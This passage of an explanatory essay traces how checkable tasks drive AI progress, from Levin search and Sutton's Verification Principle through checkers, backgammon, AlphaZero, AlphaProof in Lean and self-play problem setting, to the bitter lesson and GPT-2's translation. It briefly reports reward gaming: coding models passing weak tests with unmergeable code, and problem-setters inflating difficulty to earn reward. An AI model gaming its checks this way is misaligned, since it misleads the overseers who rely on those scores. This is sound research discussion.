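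The simplest case is hill-climbing, in which the score depends smoothly on a set of adjustable numbers. The searcher changes each number slightly, sees which changes raise the score, moves in that direction and repeats. The amount of sampling grows only in proportion to the size of the set, so adding more numbers needn't make the problem drastically harder. Minsky worried mainly that on very difficult problems the searcher may never find a slope to climb. Most small changes to the numbers leave the score the same and a few change it a lot, so the landscape consists of flat "mesas" separated by cliffs.

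RLVR is a form of hill-climbing, and Minsky's distinction explains why it works and when it fails. Changing one digit of a wrong answer almost always gives another wrong answer, so the landscape of answers is flat. Training adjusts the model's parameters instead, and a small adjustment can raise the chance of a right answer from 25% to 26%. The landscape of parameters therefore has a slope, even though the check only marks answers right or wrong. But when the model practically never succeeds, all its attempts score 0 and training has no slope to follow, as on Minsky's mesa.

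In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's general account of problem-solving, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. The test alone does little to solve a problem. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, for example, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

A good generator of candidate solutions has some of the test built into it. To solve 3X + 2 = X + 10, a crude generator tries 0, 1, 2 and 3 before reaching 4, which passes because both sides equal 14. Someone who knows algebra subtracts X and 2 from both sides, gets 2X = 8, and finds the answer on the first try. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. Strong chess players seldom considered more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the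 1970s sometimes searched a million or more.

They also saw that intelligence can't help if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates. An ideal combination lock is an example, because each combination is easy to test but you learn nothing from a near miss. Modern encryption is designed to resemble such a lock, so being able to check a key easily is little help in breaking it.

According to *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Newell hoped for a theory in which every AI method was an improvement on generate-and-test. He wanted to understand how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). Blind search is at one extreme, since it works on any problem with a test but is hopelessly slow on almost all of them.

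### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin, who defined the class NP independently of Stephen Cook, found that one general method is, in a certain sense, as fast as any specialised one. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), he stated that any search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor, plus an amount comparable to the length of the input.

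Levin nearly left this result out of his paper. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found it too abstract and was more interested in the rest of the paper. But Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything quickly while he still could. The paper was two pages long, and *The New AI* says only that the algorithm now called Levin search "may be" the one he meant. Levin's 2022 account does describe a search in the same order as Levin search.

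*Algorithmic Information Theory* explains the principle with two programs, A and B, either of which might solve the problem. You can run both at half speed and stop as soon as one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search runs all possible programs this way, but gives shorter ones more time. A program l bits long gets a 2^(−l) share of the time. The programs are written in a code where none is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

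Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that runs the programs one after another:

1. Set a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Take each program of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, and run it for t × 2^(−l) steps.
3. Check its output, and stop if the output is a correct solution.
4. If no program has succeeded, double t and go back to step 2.

The time for the check comes out of the program's share. This is how many steps programs of three lengths get at different budgets:

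| Budget t | 5-bit program | 10-bit program | 20-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | none | none |
| 1,024 | 32 | 1 | none |
| 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 1 |

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,024 steps, including the check. It succeeds when the budget reaches 1,048,576 steps. The budgets of all the rounds up to and including that one add up to just under 2.1 million steps, about 2,048 times as many as the program needs by itself. For a program of l bits, the factor is about 2^(l+1), or up to twice that if the program narrowly fails to finish in one round and finishes in the next.

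McCarthy had pointed out that no machine can match every other machine on every problem, because a machine that always outputs the same number is unbeatable when that number is the answer. Levin search gets around this obstacle because, although it can also lose to such a machine, it loses only by a factor that depends on the length of that machine's program.

That factor stays the same however large the problem gets, so theorists can ignore it, but anyone running the search cannot. For a program of 1,000 bits, about the size of 125 characters of plain text, the factor is about 10^301. Minsky's figure for chess was 10^120. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes Levin's solver as needing "only a constant factor" more time than a specialised one, which is correct but makes the solver sound much more practical than it is.

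*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a way to reduce the multiplying factor to 5. The algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the best program it has found so far. Finding the proof adds an enormous fixed delay. The algorithm doesn't need to check each program's output, but it still has to check proofs, so *Algorithmic Information Theory* is only partly right when it says that this removes the need for verification.

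Levin doubts that the constants have to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have some fairly efficient general method of guessing. He has left open whether there is an algorithm for such problems that no other can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite subset of cases. He admits that his view is "just a feeling".

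People don't start each problem from nothing, though. Chedid recalls that in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of this theory, proposed having a machine store its earlier solutions so that a new program can refer to them instead of spelling them out. If a 1,000-bit program can be rewritten as five 10-bit references, its length falls to 50 bits. The factor then falls from about 10^301 to about 2 × 10^15, which is still a lot of computing but no longer an absurd amount.

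Pretraining helps a language model in a similar way. *The New AI* writes Levin's factor as 1/P(p), where P(p) is the probability the search assigns to program p before it begins. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, and if the right answers have a total probability of P, it needs 1/P attempts on average to produce one. Levin's probabilities depend only on a program's length, whereas a language model's come from its training data. Pretraining can raise P for a competition problem from practically zero to a few per cent, so that repeated attempts produce some right answers for the check to identify.

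### What the early work didn't predict

None of these researchers used checkability to predict which tasks computers would master first. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon mostly discussed problems that came with a test, where the difficulty was in searching for a solution that passed it, so the presence of a test couldn't explain why one problem was harder than another.

Levin's result makes this precise. The time his method takes depends on the best program's length and running time, and checking matters only for the time it adds. Two tasks with equally quick checks can therefore differ in difficulty by any factor. This is a problem for the proportionality version of the verifiability claim if it is meant to compare individual tasks, but less of one if it is only about averages.

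Wei expects AI to become much smarter at tasks that have good checks than at tasks that don't, giving it a "jagged edge". This comparison probably seemed less interesting in 1961, when a program could do very little without a test or explicit rules. It became interesting once models could learn skills from text, because they could then make a fair attempt at tasks that nobody knew how to check.

### Sutton's Verification Principle

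Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, came closer to the modern claim in short notes from November 2001. On 12 November, Sutton (2001) complained that AI researchers praised complex systems that worked mainly because their designers had understood a particular problem. He thought the point of AI was to make the system itself responsible for the designers' decisions.

Three days later, Sutton (2001) argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He called this the Verification Principle. If an AI can't verify its knowledge, people have to find and correct its mistakes, so it can never grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. His slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head".

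He used early chess programs as a warning. Programmers gave them rules about which moves to make in which kinds of position, but there were too many kinds of position, and as the rules multiplied they interacted in ways nobody expected. Programs that searched through possible moves replaced these rule-based ones.

A system can check its knowledge at some levels and not at others:

| System | What it checks for itself | What people have to get right |
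|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess) | Its choice of move | The scoring function and the rules of chess |
| TD-Gammon (backgammon) | Its choice of move and its scoring function | The rules of backgammon |
| CYC (a database of general knowledge) | Nothing | Every entry |

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, checked a move by searching through the positions that could follow it. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it used a formula to score the positions where its search stopped. People had tuned that formula, and Deep Blue had no way to detect an error in it, such as overvaluing bishops. TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function by playing against itself.

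Sutton's next level is knowledge of what actions lead to. Programmers can accurately enter the result of every legal move in a board game, but they usually can't do this for actions outside games. Sutton's examples include how long the drive to work will take and whether a colleague will be in her office when he brings her a bagel. He complained that AI systems almost always relied on people to enter such knowledge by hand and treated it as correct.

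CYC, Doug Lenat's project to write down general knowledge for computers, was at the bottom. Such a database can contain the statement that birds have wings, but it cannot check whether they do.

Sutton's note of 14 November 2001 explains what checking everyday knowledge would involve. A robot may store the fact that it can reach the lunchroom by going down one floor. To verify this, it has to find the stairs, open doors, get past anyone in the way and recognise the lunchroom. The procedure for getting there is separate from the verifier, which determines whether the robot has succeeded. Sutton thought that robots of the time typically had the procedure but no verifier. If a robot mistook something for a doorway and couldn't get through, it learned nothing from the failure unless a person stepped in.

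For Sutton, knowledge is usually easy to state and hard to check, like the diet in Wei's example and unlike a Sudoku solution. He wanted researchers to work on checking it anyway. In his best example, a robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can learn to recognise things to sit on without anyone labelling chairs.

The principle looks too strong as a statement about what AI can learn. Language models have learned a great many facts by reading, including that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, which Sutton gave as typical of database AI. They checked none of these facts against the world, and people know most such facts in the same way. The principle is more accurate about *maintaining* knowledge, since a model with fixed parameters won't detect when one of its facts goes out of date.

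Sutton would probably reply that the models don't have knowledge in his sense. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, and that they have no "ground truth" because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. For him, knowledge is about what will happen, so a system can test it by waiting to see. Patel suggested that imitation could still be a useful start, because it lets a model get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton disagreed, but the evidence from RLVR favours Patel on tasks with a good check. Some models, for instance, needed examples before they could learn Qu's digit puzzles.

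### Whose check is it?

Sutton's principle requires the system to check its own knowledge against its own experience for as long as it runs. Wei and Karpathy mean a check that somebody supplies from outside the system. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero with an answer key and a compiler but released the model without them, so by Sutton's standard the model can't verify what it learned.

Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that finding a proof is more like computation or planning, and that in such problems the model is in some way given a goal. He thinks learning how the physical world behaves is different because the learner has to discover the consequences of its actions.

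His levels also help describe how an outside check can fail. A coding model in training gets feedback on whether its program passes the tests, but not on whether the tests are any good. Deep Blue similarly had no way to check its scoring function. METR's maintainers found that many programs that passed the tests weren't fit to merge, and the model could not have learned this from more practice against the same tests.

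The two kinds of check are less distinct than Sutton's principle suggests, because a system that checks itself still needs a standard from somewhere. TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function, but people had defined what counts as winning at backgammon. The robot with the chair can run its test unsupervised any number of times, but someone still had to decide what counts as sitting.

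## What did game-playing programs show?

The rules of a board game define a win, and a computer can apply them with very little computation. A program can also play as many games as computing time allows. Programs that learned from their own results therefore worked in games long before they worked in mathematics or code, and researchers later used much of the same method for language models.

### Checkers

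Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it.

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely those pieces could move. Samuel supplied the features, and the program had to find most of the weights.

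The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to try to get it out of a dead end.

To find signs of scoring errors during the game, Samuel had Alpha compare the score it had given a position with the score it reached one turn later by looking ahead. If the first score was 5 and the second was 9, the position had been better than the first score suggested, so the features in Alpha's favour should be given more weight.

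But both scores come from the same formula, and Samuel saw that a program could make them agree without learning anything about checkers, for example by counting the squares on the board, which never change. He prevented this by setting a fixed value for being ahead in pieces. If he had reversed the sign of that value, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

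Samuel's checkers program became a better-than-average player, but after 28 games it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much stronger version that still couldn't outplay the masters.

### Backgammon

TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, used a neural network to judge positions. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network estimates the likely outcome from any position. The program scores every legal move this way and plays the best one, for both sides. After each move it changes the network's weights, w, by

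α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × [∇Y(t) + λ∇Y(t−1) + λ²∇Y(t−2) + …]

Here Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and ∇Y(t) is the direction to change the weights to raise that estimate. The small number α sets the size of the change, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier estimates. If White's estimated chance of winning goes from 60% to 70% in one move, the 60% was probably too low, so the rule raises it slightly. With λ = 0.7, the estimate one step earlier counts 70% as much in the correction, and the one before that counts 49% as much.

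At the end of the game, the program adjusts its last estimate towards the actual result instead of another estimate. It adjusts earlier estimates towards this better-informed last estimate, so over many games, information about who wins spreads back to the opening. Samuel's Alpha had no such correction from game results during play, so Samuel had to set a fixed value for a piece by hand.

Tesauro started the network with random weights. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people, but within a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

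For the versions that challenged the best human players, Tesauro also added Neurogammon's hand-designed features. In 1991 the program lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. A later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had made the same risky move after certain opening rolls, and nearly all switched to another after seeing the program's analysis. Training a program only to copy experts would have taught it the old move.

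Tesauro thought the dice were part of the reason self-play worked. They produce a wide variety of positions and help ensure that even two random players eventually finish a game. Without dice, a program playing itself may reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### Go, chess and shogi

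In March 2016 a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. That version of AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then from playing itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a loop with four steps:

1. The network takes in a position and gives each move a probability, p. It also estimates the result of the game, v.
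2. A search tries 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that turn out well. The share of the search that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
3. The program chooses a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules supply the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
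4. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the next games use the improved network.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 10%. The search finds that the capture loses a large group of stones, so it mostly explores the quiet move. Training then makes the network give the quiet move a higher probability in similar positions, and the next search can use the time saved to look further ahead.

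Training does this by reducing the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network expected a slight advantage, v = 0.2, and the player lost, this term is (−1.2)², or 1.44. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages very large parameters. The first term keeps the training loop from becoming circular, because the search relies on the network's own estimates wherever it stops before the end of a game, and those estimates can be checked only against the results of finished games.

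AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. Master had used human data and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that practice with a reliable check can take a program beyond what imitation alone achieves. But the search also contributed a great deal, since the larger AlphaGo Zero network was rated 5,185 with it and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

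AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give these figures:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent in a 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
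| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times are short because about 5,000 specialised chips were playing games at once. Someone playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play AlphaZero's 44 million training games. In its matches, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, which fits Newell and Simon's view that the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

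DeepMind used the same general method for each game but trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero therefore doesn't support the hope that practice on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks.

### Why play against yourself?

A beginner program that played only Stockfish would lose every game, like a model practising on problems far too hard for it. It would learn to expect a loss from every position, so its search would have no basis for choosing one move over another.

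A player matched against a copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether it is a beginner or a champion. Because the result stays uncertain, the player can always learn from it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how each small improvement in the program also raises the quality of the games it learns from. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the program improves.

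DeepMind tried two ways of choosing the opponent. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far, which a new version could replace only by winning 55% of the games between them, much as Alpha had to beat Beta. AlphaZero always used the latest version. Both programs added random noise to their choice of moves, which Tesauro had suspected would be necessary in games without dice.

### What carries over to other work

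Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he said that many economically important problems lack such rules. Tesauro made a similar point about robots and financial trading. A program can play unlimited simulated games of backgammon, but a trading program may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from.

Self-play in board games relies on five things, and only some of them exist for other tasks:

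| | Proof in Lean | Computer program | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | yes | for the programming language, but often not for what the user wants | no |
| Perfect simulator | yes | partly: a computer can run the program, but without its real users | no |
| Undisputed result | yes, for the statement as written | only as far as the tests go | no |
| Unlimited restarts | yes | yes, in a test environment | no |
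| Evenly matched opponent | no | no | rival companies, but no copies to practise against |

Writing computer programs shares most of the features of games, but its results can be disputed. METR found that maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. Proving theorems shares all of those features except an opponent. In 2017, Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", including protein folding and the search for new materials, but proofs resemble games much more closely than those problems do.

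### Lean in place of the win

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a statement in an exact form and proves it with commands called tactics, each of which carries out a step of the argument. Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved, and updates both after each tactic. When nothing remains, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

Euclid's theorem says that for any whole number n, there is a prime larger than n. One useful tactic defines p as the smallest factor, other than 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The user must then prove that p is prime and that it is larger than n. The second part holds because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. If the user skips that reasoning, the goal stays open, however obvious it seems. But the kernel checks a proof only against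 the statement it receives, so if someone mistranslates a theorem into Lean, a valid proof of the mistranslation will pass.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, treats theorem-proving as a one-player game, won by finding a proof that Lean accepts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, guiding a search adapted from AlphaZero's. Each tactic subtracts one point, which encourages short proofs. If a goal splits into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, and the score depends on the longest branch.

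### What AlphaProof needed besides the check

AlphaZero could start from random moves because every game of chess ends in a win, loss or draw. Random tactics would practically never prove an interesting theorem, so AlphaProof needed a better start. Its network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

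The prover also needed a supply of statements to prove, whereas a Go program can start every game from an empty board and get new situations from its opponent's moves. People had written far too few statements in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

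Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 test problems at Olympiad level, the final system produced a correct translation on its first try only 60% of the time. Wrong translations were still useful, because each was an exact statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. Even with a perfect check available for proofs, producing the statements took more computing than the main stage of reinforcement learning, about 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips) compared with 80,000.

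Another program chose which problems AlphaProof attempted. It favoured new problems and those with mixed results, and gave low priority to those AlphaProof always or never solved. This kept the problems at about the right difficulty, as playing against a copy of itself does for a Go program.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again after seeing the question. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practised on them together with the original. The gains were large, though expensive:

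| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Undergraduate Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepMind (2024) announced on 25 July 2024 that its systems had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

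The conditions were in some ways easier than those for human contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days of extra training. Some questions asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Combining a model that guesses well with a reliable checker can work well even when neither could solve the problem alone.

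Both problems AlphaProof failed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It was also weaker in combinatorics on past Olympiad problems, where with extra training it solved only 20.3%, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. Lean checks all three equally well, so the quality of the check can't explain the gap. This is a practical example of the problem that Levin's result poses for the proportionality version of the verifiability claim. The practice material may explain part of the gap, since the translation system translated 81.3% of the algebra test problems correctly but only 33.3% of those in combinatorics.

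### Can a language model set its own problems?

If a model could write its own exercises, it might never run out of problems at the right level. *Absolute Zero* (2025) proposes that a single model both set and solve tasks, without human examples of tasks. An environment, such as a computer that runs code, confirms that each task is valid and checks the answer. The model earns rewards for solving tasks and for setting ones that are difficult but learnable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related system, R-Zero, which trains two copies of a model, one of which learns to pose problems at the edge of what the other can solve.

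The early gains often don't last. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this to repetition that is hard to notice. A model may reword its problems but keep testing the same skill, or return to kinds of problem it set several rounds earlier.

Some of these systems also have no outside check and reward the solver for giving the answer it gives most often. A model trained this way can become perfectly consistent and still be wrong, which is close to the problem Samuel avoided by fixing the value of a piece. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which safeguards keep such training from collapsing. A strict filter on the tasks admitted to the training set kept training stable under every reward they tried, even the reward for consistency. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites this work as showing that collapse is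 the default when either the filter or the reward fails, but the experiments suggest that the filter is what matters.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking the questions can be more important than checking the answers. In chess, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and it can set a harder test only by playing better moves, but a model that writes problems can make them harder in useless ways. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found this even in Lean, where every accepted proof is correct. They argue that over long training runs, the problem-setter learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver, and progress stops.

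They added a third role, a guide that scores each new problem for how natural it is and how relevant to the unsolved problems the system is aiming at. With the guide, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level where their best ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion. This comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it had trained towards its targets for 200 rounds, while the large one had only four attempts at each problem. The improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative, and it came from a language model's ratings of which problems were worth solving, which Lean can't check.

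## Does the bitter lesson presuppose a way to score attempts?

AlphaZero did not learn from human games, yet it beat chess and shogi programs that contained decades of human knowledge. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, throughout AI research, general methods that can use growing computing power have repeatedly ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the subject.

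The two general methods are search, which tries many possibilities, and learning. He argues that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan each project as if the available power were fixed. With fixed power, adding human knowledge is about the only way to improve a program, and at first it works. Then progress levels off, partly because the added knowledge makes the program too complicated to benefit from faster machines, and a simpler method with more computing overtakes it. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had preferred the approach based on human knowledge.

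Sutton never says that the bitter lesson depends on being able to tell good results from bad ones, but all four of his examples come from fields where people could do so.

### What scored the attempts

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second. The result of a game showed whether the program was any good, but during the search a formula had to score each position. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, points out in a reply to Sutton that this formula used roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature, which was critical in the second game against Kasparov, gave a rook about half the usual credit for a column blocked by a pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Experts had found many of the features by studying games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost,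 so people were turning game results into a score that the search could use. Deep Blue needed both the search and the knowledge, which makes it a weaker example of Sutton's lesson than Sutton suggests.

In Go, the rules supplied the result, and self-play turned it into a learned estimate of who was winning.

Speech recognition programs were scored on how closely their output matched the words that the speaker had said. Sutton describes a competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. DARPA made the scoring more systematic in a new programme in 1986, judging projects by how well they did on shared collections of data. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes one collection that the programme produced, TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 people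 each reading ten sentences. Some researchers had objected to being tested twice a year, but they were soon running the tests themselves every hour.

For computer vision, the score was agreement with labels people had given photographs. Sutton mentions the neural networks that replaced hand-designed edge detectors, but not the labels. To build ImageNet, the most influential collection, researchers used search engines to find candidate pictures for each noun. About 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries then checked whether each picture matched its noun. Like Wei's answer keys, these labels were prepared in advance, so a computer could later mark a network's answers instantly.

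### The unstated premise

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) notes that the objective was easy to quantify in all four fields. The post replies to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had suggested that companies may not need to understand their own messy procedures before handing work to AI. He wrote that an agent might learn from the outputs alone if a company can define quality and supply enough examples. According to the post, most organisations find it very hard to say what they want, and people game the numerical targets that organisations set instead.

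Sutton's argument needs the premise in Mollick's "if," though Sutton leaves it out. Suppose a computer generates a billion floor plans for a hospital. A thousand times more computing power would produce a trillion, but without a way to rank the plans, there would be no basis for choosing which to keep or when to stop. A plan picked at random from the trillion would be no better on average than one picked from the billion. Learning also needs a way to score attempts, because training changes a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces a measured error.

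Some experimental work also supports this. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) compares ways to get a language model to use extra computing when it solves problems. One is to train the model to imitate written-out searches, without rewards. Methods that use verification, either in training or when the model answers, make better use of the extra computing. Even the imitation method needed somebody to know the answers, since every search the model copied ended in a correct solution.

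Sutton also assumes a measure of success when he calls methods "effective". Without an agreed measure, people can't easily see that one method has beaten another. His examples therefore had to come from fields with a score, and they can't show what more computing would do elsewhere. He told Patel in 2025 that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and needn't apply to the next 70.

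Having a score doesn't guarantee that general methods win, though. Nielsen's counterexample is factoring a large number into primes. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying, but he says human insight into algorithms has contributed far more to progress than faster computers have. Chess has a similar case. Leela, which learned by playing itself, used a large neural network. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, the developers of its rival Stockfish trained a network hundreds of times smaller, put it inside their own carefully engineered search, and overtook Leela.

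### Skills that nobody set out to score

Language models look like a counterexample to the premise. Pretraining scores only how well they predict the next token, yet they learned to translate and summarise.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was an early demonstration. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on about 8 million web pages and then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, as people do online before summarizing a long post. To get a translation, they showed the model a few pairs of English and French sentences and then a sentence to translate.

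GPT-2 had learned these skills, but it performed them poorly. On a standard measure of overlap with summaries written by people, it averaged 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article averaged 21.0. Without the "TL;DR:" its score fell to 15.0, so the model had at least learned to connect the phrase with summarizing. From French into English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues were still surprised by GPT-2's result, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data. A later search found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text.

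Their explanation is that the prediction score already contains scores for other tasks. In pretraining, the error on a passage of tokens s₁, s₂, … is

−log p(s₁) − log p(s₂ | s₁) − log p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) − …

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Now suppose that the passage is an English sentence followed by its French translation. The terms for the French tokens are exactly the error that a translation system would try to reduce. If the model raises its probability for a French word from 1% to 50%, that word's term falls from 4.6 to 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and so the total falls by 3.9. A model with the lowest possible total must also have the lowest possible error on the French part, or it could improve further by translating better.

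Real models never reach that minimum, and Radford and colleagues found in a simplified test that models learned a task much more slowly this way than by training on it directly. The argument also works only if the training text contains translations. GPT-2's training text included some, in remarks such as one person's complaint that the word "perfume" sounds better in French.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, counted the translations that appeared by accident in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences across 44 languages, although only 0.34% of the documents or fragments they examined contained any. They then trained smaller versions of PaLM without those pairs. For the most common languages, a model with 1 billion parameters lost 7.4 BLEU points when translating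 into English without examples. A model with 8 billion parameters often lost only 2 or 3 points.

So accidental examples explain part of the ability, and a smaller part in the larger model. The rest may have come from a more general grasp of both languages, but some of it may have come from translations that the search missed, since it couldn't detect anything shorter than a sentence. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) suggests that short translations matter. In models trained without added translated text, accuracy on individual words depended on how much bilingual material happened to be in the data. When the researchers added translated text only at the start of training, the models lost the ability to translate after that text ran out.

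### A training objective is different from a check on the task

A training objective is whatever number the training tries to improve. A check on the task shows whether the system has done what people want. The two can be the same, closely related or quite far apart:

| System | What the search or training tries to improve | What would check the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Its predictions of who wins and of the moves its search prefers | The result of the game |
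| Deep Blue | The formula's score for a position | The result of the game |
| Speech recogniser | Agreement with transcripts | What the speaker said |
| Image classifier | Agreement with people's labels | What the photograph shows |
| GPT-2, when translating | The probability of the next token on web pages | Whether the translation keeps the meaning |

If a web page mistranslates "library" as "librairie", the French word for a bookshop, pretraining on that page makes a model more likely to repeat the mistake. Pretraining also penalises a good translation that differs from the one on the page. GPT-2's training therefore scored every word it predicted but never tested whether a translation was right.

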